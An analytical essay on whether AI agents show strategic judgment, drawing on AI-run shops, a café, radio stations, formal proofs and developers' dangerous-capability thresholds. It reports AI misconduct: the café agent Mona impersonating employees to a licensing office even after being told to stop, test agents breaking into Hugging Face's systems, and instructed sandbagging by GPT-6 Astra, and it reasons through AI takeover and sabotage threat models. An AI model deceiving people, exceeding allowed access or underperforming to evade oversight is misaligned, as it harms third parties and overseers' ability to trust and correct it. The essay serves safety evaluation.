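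An experiment would be more informative than any of these trends. Researchers could train one copy of a model further on coding and another on research decisions whose outcomes are known but hidden from it, then test both in a field neither had practised in. If the second copy's judgment improved about as readily as models' coding has, the shortage of checkable feedback was the main obstacle. If its judgment improved only in the field where it had practised, it probably learned that field's habits. If coding practice alone improved judgment just as much, there would be little reason to treat judgment as a distinct ability. Enough past decisions with known outcomes would be hard to find, because research groups rarely record the directions they considered and turned down.

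## Who chose the direction in real projects

IdeaTaste and SnyderBench judge research proposals without anyone carrying them out. AI agents have also done large parts of real projects, from famous proofs to managing a café in Stockholm. When such a project succeeds, the AI may get credit for strategic choices that people made. To prevent this, it helps to ask who picked the aim, who divided the work, who decided when to stop or change course, and what the AI did alone.

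### Hard problems that people chose

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

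The model did not have to find good problems. It also didn't need to tell which of the 4,000 it could solve, because it could try them all. A mathematician has to choose because each attempt can take months. Someone who tries ten problems in a decade, picks them at random and succeeds at the model's rate will solve about one.

Attempts can also be very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding solutions to ten earlier problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, though people then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. When a computer can check the answers, the choice of problem may matter less because people can try every problem, but businesses rarely have that option.

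According to Anthropic, AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859, has produced new mathematics. Generations of mathematicians had already established that the problem was worth solving, though that didn't make the mathematics easier.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. This August, Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that people had expected the job to take years. Dozens of agents did it in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

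Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the goal. People wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of it, though Peng occasionally set priorities, such as telling the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

The agents divided the work themselves, but only after people gave them a way to keep track of it. In early attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that maps how the theorems depend on one another. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next.

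Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, gives examples of sensible planning. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. One agent noticed that a step another had estimated at a few days depended on a theorem that had been estimated to take months. But the agents were bad at estimating their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

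The bad estimate did little harm, because Lean confirmed each step and the general route was known. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Wiles had to find a route without knowing whether it would work, and after he announced his proof, he spent a year repairing a gap in it. The project is excellent evidence that agents can organise an enormous amount of tactical work, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a direction when nobody knows which one will work.

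The company Axiom Math announced a similar result on 26 October, for the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that dozens of agents produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Axiom's staff directed the agents, so this project is weaker evidence than the Fermat one that agents can divide such work without help.

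### The disputed gene search

People disagree about who chose the direction of one biology project. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

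Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's response that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

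That response addresses copying but not guidance. People made most of the strategic choices in advance if they told the agents to look for unfamiliar enzymes beside a certain kind of repeated DNA, but they left those choices to the agents if they asked only for something new and interesting. A complete record of the instructions, including any given after early results, would show which happened. The overlap with Copenhagen doesn't prove guidance, because two groups can follow the same promising lead independently, though a more obvious lead would have taken less judgment to follow.

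Anthropic describes its own role more clearly in *Claude accelerates protein design*, which covers another biology project. People chose the target proteins and asked Claude to design molecules that would bind to them. In one version, they also limited the work to 48 hours and 12,500 hours of processor time. The models had to find good designs, but they did not have to decide which proteins mattered or whether the work was worth more time.

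### Claudius and its chief executive

Agents have made more of the decisions in business. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which also designed Vending-Bench, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, but people still set the aim. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes instructions that told the agent to make a profit from a vending machine and advised it on order sizes. Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

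Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which weekly losses largely stopped. Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering customers, and considers such procedures among the most effective changes. Employees were also tiring of pressing it for discounts. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

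Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Adding a strategist is unlikely to help if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it directs.

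The improved results were due partly to people who corrected the agents. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such deals. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic, not the agents, decided that Claudius should open branches in New York and London, because staff there wanted them.

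### A shop that asks the Board

Andon Labs has since given its agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna then designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna had a lot of freedom, but people had already made the decision that was hardest to reverse, which was to sign the lease.

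Luna has not made a profit. About five months after opening, $60,000 of the money was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from 13 days after the store opened, describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no person approved beforehand. SFGate's reporter wrote that people had to approve every decision. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, and the post gave only a few examples in response to an online request for logs showing which decisions were human.

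The post also says that Luna takes "strategic uncertainties" to the Board, its name for the people who oversee it. If Luna does this regularly, the shop is a poor test of strategic judgment, because the agent passes the hardest questions to people. Knowing when to ask for help is a sign of good judgment, but it doesn't show what the agent would have decided alone.

A small human intervention led to a dismissal in August. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. People at Andon Labs eventually noticed that there was a decision to make and told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

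### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days failed to order bread in time.

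AP (2026) reported that after about a month, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Andon Labs blamed some of the strange orders on Mona's limited memory, since it forgot what it had already bought. That could explain the gloves, but it is less convincing for the 120 eggs described in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), because the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

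These are mostly tactical errors, and fixing them would not have been enough. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten sales at $8 each (an invented price) would bring in $80, which would not pay one barista for a full day. The café needed many more customers or a different kind of business. Closing might have saved the most money, but Mona's instructions were to run a café.

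Profit is also an awkward measure of these agents because the people around them have other aims. Andon Labs told PYMNTS, in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, that the café was meant to expose failures in AI agents and was not a commercial venture. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the shop's lead employee said the staff were "not pushing sales". An AI manager whose employees aren't trying to sell is at a disadvantage even if its plan is good.

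Tests in real businesses still reveal behaviour that a simulation might never produce. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would answer a person faster. After people told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. Few designers of a simulated café would think to include a licensing office that an agent could deceive.

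### Four stations with the same instructions

It is hard to tell how much of the losses the agents caused, because no person ran a similar shop or café with the same money and premises, and many new cafés run by people also lose money. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgment. None had made a meaningful profit despite regular intervention. This fits the distinction between tactical skill and strategic judgment, but it is the lab's own impression of models that are now more than a year old.

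Andon Labs' test with four radio stations came closer to a controlled comparison. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each received the same instructions and $20, and had to choose the programmes and find sponsors. Over six months they earned only a few hundred dollars in total. Gemini won the only real sponsorship, worth $45, while Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air (Barrett Media, 2026), though its station kept broadcasting.

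By August the ranking had changed, and Claude, the agent that had tried to quit, was earning the most. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, reports that since a public launch in May, Claude's station had earned $2,662, Gemini's $1,948, GPT's $586 and Grok's $505. With one station per model, nobody can tell whether Claude found a better direction or its on-air protests attracted curious listeners. Several stations per model, and a few run by people on the same budget, would help to answer that.

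Selective publicity also affects how capable these agents seem. Companies announce the theorems their models prove, while reporters like to cover failures, such as a café that had 120 eggs and no stove. This selection may explain part of the apparent contrast between the agents' success in mathematics and their failures at running shops. OpenAI's release is more informative than most because the number of problems attempted is known, so readers can calculate a success rate.

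The mathematics projects also can't show that models choose problems badly, since nobody asked the models to choose. OpenAI's list would be a convenient place to start testing this. Before a new model attempts the problems, it could pick the 100 it thinks are most worth solving and within its reach, and mathematicians could pick 100 by the same criteria. Testers could then compare how many problems from each selection the model solves, and ask other mathematicians, who don't know who picked which problems, how much the solutions matter.

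## Which ability the safety thresholds depend on

Safety rules also have to account for who chooses the strategy. An AI that relies on people for its strategy can still be dangerous if those people want to do harm. It may also be less dangerous than you would expect from its test scores, if the harm would require it to plan alone. Developers compare a model's abilities with dangerous-capability thresholds, the levels at which they have said they will strengthen safeguards. Most of these thresholds describe an outcome, such as a working cyberattack or faster AI research, and don't specify how much of the strategy has to come from the model.

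### What the frameworks say

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold is met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

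These conditions require different abilities. A model that replaced all researchers would need strategic judgment, because researchers choose what to work on. But if models ran experiments much faster, progress could double while people still made those choices.

Another threshold in the policy covers misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. It applies to systems that are widely relied on, have access to sensitive assets, and have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", if they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

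OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, has a threshold that includes strategic ability. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and during development for a model rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" when given only a high-level goal. The second condition is about planning, but a model can be rated Critical by meeting only the first.

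For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps roughly as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, who would mostly carry out other people's plans. Critical requires either a superhuman research scientist or a sustained period in which new generations of models arrive about five times as fast as in 2024. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from today's systems that are superhuman at narrow tasks.

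The framework also lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, alongside autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance on tests. The Decoder describes these as areas where understanding is limited or evaluation methods are insufficient. OpenAI has therefore named an ability close to strategic judgment without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does contain risk tiers for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

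The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. It requires them to assess risks including loss of control and cyber offence, and it lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the relevant capabilities. This is the most direct reference to strategy in any of these frameworks, but the code lists it only for consideration and sets no level at which it triggers safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind distinguishes between accelerating AI research and fully automating a research team.

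### Which tests decided the matter

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity before releasing it in September. Most of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about finding security flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent on one benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in Astra's training data, so it built another version from flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra did much better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

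One test came close to isolating the ability to choose a research direction. OpenAI's security experts normally tell an agent which part of a program to attack and steer it away from dead ends. In this test, they could supervise only for safety and validation and could not influence the research. Astra, working with up to 64 subagents, took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also broke into a protected operating system within 12 hours.

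Astra evidently chose its own direction well enough to succeed. But OpenAI did not report a matching run with expert advice, so nobody can tell how much Astra would have gained from better choices. With 64 subagents, Astra could also follow many leads at once instead of picking the best one.

OpenAI used five of its own tests for self-improvement and decided that Astra falls short of High. In one, Astra had to debug 41 research experiments whose problems had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 78 per cent, below OpenAI's indicative level for High. The other tests included speeding up the training of a small language model and entering machine-learning competitions. The most strategic test gave the agent five hours and one processor to improve an existing model. The agent chose the data and the training method, but OpenAI supplied the target, and intermediate scores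 showed whether a choice was working.

These tests suit the High threshold fairly well, because a good engineering assistant mostly needs tactical skill. They would be weak evidence about the Critical threshold, since none requires the model to decide what is worth researching. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model with unmatched "judgment" in professional work, but none of the five tests measured judgment separately.

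Anthropic's decisions rely more on overall assessment. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either, and Anthropic judged it "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

Outside evaluations have taken some account of judgment. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 and saw it choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. METR also concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but did not say how much the poor choices contributed to that conclusion. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of conceptual argument, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic,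 including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

### The line at a factor of two

The condition about doubling has become harder to dismiss. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

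That review was part of a broader 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

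Even a precise figure would not measure judgment, because the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Models could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but much more slowly at choosing research directions. This matters less for the doubling condition than it may seem, because faster progress in hacking or weapons research could be dangerous whoever chose the direction.

Anthropic also narrowed the condition in July. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. It reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven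 difficult to operationalize".

### Which threats need strategy

Whether weak strategic judgment limits a threat also depends on whether a person can supply the strategy and whether the AI can recover from failure.

| Threat | Strategic judgment the AI needs | Can a person supply it? | Are failed attempts cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software the attacker can copy | Little | Yes | Yes |
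| A long attack on a defended network | Some | Yes | No, they may alert the defenders |
| Speeding up AI research | Little | Yes | Often, if experiments are small |
| Replacing a whole research staff | A great deal | No, by definition | Only where results come quickly |
| One act of sabotage by a trusted AI | Varies | Possibly | No |
| Takeover by an AI acting alone | A great deal | No | No |

Finding software flaws is almost purely tactical. The aim is clear, an attack either works or doesn't, and an agent can test it privately on its own copy of the program. A long attack on a live network is harder to plan, because the defenders respond and an early mistake can end it. The outside testing company Irregular ran Astra on ten long attack scenarios, and the model completed nine at least once. However, in the tests covered by Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the agent lost only time when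 an attempt failed. The system card also reports that Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

AI can make a research team much faster without replacing it. In a hypothetical 100-day project, people spend 20 days choosing directions and interpreting results and 80 days carrying out the work. If AI does the 80 days' work in eight, the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast, and people still make every strategic decision. Faster execution alone could never make the project more than five times as fast, because the other 20 days would remain. Exceeding that limit would require AI to take over those decisions too. The whole field would not necessarily advance 3.6 times as fast, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress, according to Anthropic's policy.

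A takeover by an AI acting alone would be a strategic task by nearly every criterion used here. The AI would have to commit early to a plan, pursue it for a long time while people responded, and guess about a situation nobody has been in before. It could not practise the whole plan, and a failure might be irreversible. It would also need tactical skill at each stage, so a serious weakness in either strategic judgment or tactical skill could make the takeover fail.

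Sabotage is less demanding. Anthropic's policy mentions AI systems that could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge the systems' safety. An AI that already had the necessary access might need to take only a few well-chosen actions, and its successor could take the remaining steps. Knowing that an AI can't run a company for 500 days would therefore be little reassurance that it couldn't carry out this kind of sabotage.

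### Should weak strategy count in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under Anthropic's policy, an early case against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations". One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A safety case about takeover could similarly rely on poor strategic judgment. A model that repeatedly commits to bad plans and fails to revise them is less likely to succeed with a plan that has to survive months of setbacks. The tests with simulated companies and real shops provide some evidence that recent agents have had this weakness.

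There are four main replies, and they are not equally strong for every threat.

One reply is that people can supply the missing strategy. This is convincing for misuse, because a better exploit helps a criminal who has already chosen a target, whether or not the model could have chosen it. Anthropic's research also accelerated recently while its models apparently still couldn't replace its staff, which supports the reply. But many people who want to cause harm are poor planners and can't supply good strategy. Even a good plan doesn't make up for every weakness in execution. In Earthborne Rangers, models given an experienced player's advice improved but still finished far below him. The reply also doesn't answer the argument that an AI acting alone would fail, unless the AI could persuade or pay people to plan for it.

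Many attempts can also substitute for judgment when each takes few resources. OpenAI's mathematics release is the best example, because the model could try about 4,000 problems without having to choose among them. Similarly, across Irregular's ten long hacking scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, but it solved 90 per cent of the scenarios at least once. The second figure matters more to an attacker who can keep trying.

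The argument fails where a failed attempt can end the whole effort. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads with probability c to discovery, after which no more attempts are possible. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + c − pc)

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and no risk of detection, an agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure carries a 20 per cent risk of detection, the chance of ever succeeding is only 0.05/0.24, or about 21 per cent. Better judgment about which attempt to make could raise the chance per attempt to 10 per cent and the overall chance to about 36 per cent. Strategic judgment is therefore worth more when failure has serious consequences, as it would in a takeover. Repetition also helps only if the agent can recognise success. In InnovationEval, models reran experiments until one scored better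 by luck, and ended up no closer to a real discovery.

Strong evidence supports a third reply, that a weakness can disappear between one model and the next. GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model in July, solved 34 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, while Astra, which followed in September, solved 86. On OpenAI's test of breaking out of restricted software environments, the score rose from one to 10 out of 22. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its argument. Strategy-related scores can also change quickly. In Earthborne Rangers, models went from learning almost nothing to learning a good deal within five months.

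Not every score jumped, though. On a test of predicting how changes to a virus shell affect its assembly, Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. A large gain in hacking therefore doesn't show that strategic judgment has made a similar gain, but it does show that a developer cannot assume last year's weakness still exists. A safety case that relies on a model's poor strategic judgment may not hold for its successor, even if it was sound for the model tested.

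The last reply is that a model may do worse in a test than it could. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are not evidence that it has underperformed on its own initiative. Underperformance would still be easy to hide in a strategy test, because results vary so much between runs and nobody knows what a good score would be.

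A model can score below its ability without any intent to deceive. In one biology test, Astra refused many questions because of its safety training and scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 per cent. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. In a long game, a poor harness or badly compressed notes can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI treats its evaluations as a "lower bound" on what a model can do, because a low score may only mean that the test failed to bring out an ability.

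Together, the replies refute any general claim that a model is safe because it is poor at strategy. They still allow a narrower argument, that a particular model is currently unlikely to take over by itself. That argument requires new tests for every new model and good evidence that the tests showed the model's full ability.

### Two ways to misjudge a model

A tester can wrongly judge a dangerous model safe because it plays long games badly. An agent that bankrupts every simulated company it runs might still be able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and help someone attack the computers that run it.

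An incident at OpenAI in July shows how little strategy a harmful act may need. Agents working on a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if this incident didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. The dispute was about how powerful the attack was, not whether the agents had a long-term plan. Agents that scored low on strategy could still have done this harm.

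The opposite error is to restrict a harmless model because it is good at tactical tasks. A model might excel at chess puzzles, computer-checked proofs and small programming repairs, yet be unable to help much with an attack or to act for long without direction. If a developer treated those scores as signs that the model could take over, people would lose a useful tool for no gain in safety. Even justified restrictions make a model less useful. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

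The same score can lead to either error, depending on the threat. A model's great skill at writing exploits is a good reason for restrictions against cyberattack, but only weak evidence that it can run a research programme. Poor strategic judgment is somewhat reassuring if the model acts alone, but offers almost no reassurance if it works for a competent criminal. A single danger rating would hide these differences, just as a total score hides whether a model failed because of a bad plan or bad execution.

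Developers are also likely to learn about the two errors at different speeds. Users complain within days when a safeguard blocks harmless work, but a wrongly cleared model may cause no visible harm for months and then cause a great deal. In Hogarth's terms, this is a "wicked" environment for whoever sets the thresholds, because the earliest feedback comes mostly from people who want fewer restrictions.

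## Criteria for testing strategic judgment separately

A developer cannot set a threshold for strategic judgment without a score for it, and most existing tests score it together with tactical skill. The nine criteria below are a synthesis that no source proposes as a set, though several studies already meet one or two of them. Each criterion addresses a failure in an existing test.

| Criterion | Failure it responds to |
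|---|---|
| 1. Cross several strategists with several executors | The Civilization V study had one tactical layer, so its ranking may not hold with another |
| 2. Include a random strategist, a rule-based one and skilled people | The Civilization VI study had no such players on the same interface, so nobody knows how poor three wins in 23 games is |
| 3. Let the agent choose among aims | People chose the 4,000 mathematics problems for OpenAI's model |
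| 4. Let results come well after commitment | The SAGA games stopped at turn 150, before extra buildings could prove their worth |
| 5. Change the rules or the world unannounced | PlanBench's prompts state every change, so the model never has to notice one |
| 6. Judge decisions on what was knowable, over repeated runs, as well as by outcome | CEO-Bench ranks models by the best of three runs |
| 7. Search for exploits, remove them and score again | One card gave GPT-6 Astra perfect scores in Earthborne Rangers |
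| 8. Vary the harness, and check that missing information was available | Briefings raised some Civilization V ratings by up to 75 points and lowered another by 99 |
| 9. Report the two abilities with separate error ranges | Game Arena's planning and tactics scores come from the same results |

### Strategists, executors and reference players

*PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents in which one language model plans and another carries out the steps, comes close to meeting the first criterion. It tests several planners with several executors. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the system scored about 30 per cent, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the planner and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor, it scored about 50 per cent. The better planner therefore added about 20 points, while the better executor added almost nothing when the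 planner was weak. Because PEAR supplies the task, these results are evidence of how well a model plans towards a given goal, but not of how well it chooses goals.

The executors must also be able to follow the plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that a simple executor shared by all planners has particular trouble preserving hierarchical plans, which divide a goal into smaller goals. A test using only that executor would favour strategists that write simple plans, so at least one executor should be able to handle elaborate ones.

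Comparing a model with reference players shows what its score means. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) tested language models on a card game of chance and hidden information. Qwen3-30B discussed the odds of the deck well in its written reasoning, and someone who read only that would have overrated its play. It won exactly half its games against an opponent that moved at random. The strongest attack in the game makes the opponent take all the turns the attacker still owes, plus two more. Programs trained on the game used it in 31.9 per cent of their attacks, but Qwen3-30B used it in 0.6 per cent, although its prompt stated the rule.

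Skilled people are the most expensive reference players. With bonuses of up to 50 per cent for high scores, the 15 people who played Earthborne Rangers for Epoch AI could have cost it about $40,000. People also can't start afresh, so Epoch AI had to measure their learning by comparing each person's first games with their last, whereas it could compare separate long and short runs by a model.

### A crossed test, worked through

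Suppose models A and B each direct executors X and Y in a strategy game. Each pairing plays 400 games against the same opponents, and the table shows the percentage it wins. The figures are invented.

| | Executor X | Executor Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategist A** | 62 | 48 | 55 |
| **Strategist B** | 50 | 44 | 47 |
| **Average** | 56 | 46 | |

The main effect of the strategist is the difference between the row averages, and the main effect of the executor is the difference between the column averages. The interaction is how much A's lead over B changes from one executor to the other.

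| Effect | Calculation | Points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist, A over B | 55 − 47 | 8 | 3 to 13 |
| Executor, X over Y | 56 − 46 | 10 | 5 to 15 |
| Interaction | (62 − 50) − (48 − 44) | 8 | −2 to 18 |

A is the better strategist on average across these two executors. Its lead is 12 points with X (range 5 to 19) but only 4 points with Y (range −3 to 11), so a company that will use Y has no strong reason to prefer A. The range for the interaction includes zero, so we cannot tell from 1,600 games whether A's advantage depends on the executor.

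The table only compares A with B, and both could be poor strategists. A row for the rule-based strategist would show whether either is better than fixed rules. A row for the best known plan would show how far each model's strategy falls short of that plan. If X and Y are the same two models in the executor's role, each model gets a strategy score and an execution score, each with its own error range.

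Error ranges matter especially for claims that a model has a particular strength. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much their twelve models differed in which card games suited them, compared with how much they differed overall. The ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.34 when they corrected for chance, so nearly half of the apparent specialisation was noise.

### How many games a test needs

The number of games depends mostly on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. If two agents play the same opponents and win with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number each must play is about

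n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference between equal agents. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For win rates of 60 and 50 per cent, n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 games per agent. Distinguishing win rates of 55 and 50 per cent takes about four times as many games.

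A crossed test can detect a 10-point main effect with about 770 games in total, because both executors' games count towards each strategist's average. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times as many, about 770 in each of the four pairings.

Andrews and colleagues put a full Civilization VI game at $31 to $229 in model fees and two to eight hours of play. Two arms of 385 games each would therefore cost between $24,000 and $176,000 and take two to eight months on one computer. The Civilization V games cost an average of $34, so the 1,600 games in the worked example would cost about $55,000.

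Turn-by-turn progress estimates reduce the number of games needed because they provide more information per game. A win count doesn't distinguish an agent that led for 300 turns and lost at the end from one that collapsed early. Suppose that each game instead gives an average standing between 0 and 1, that the better agent's standing is 0.06 higher on average, and that standings have a standard deviation of 0.2 (these figures are also invented). About 175 games per agent would then be enough.

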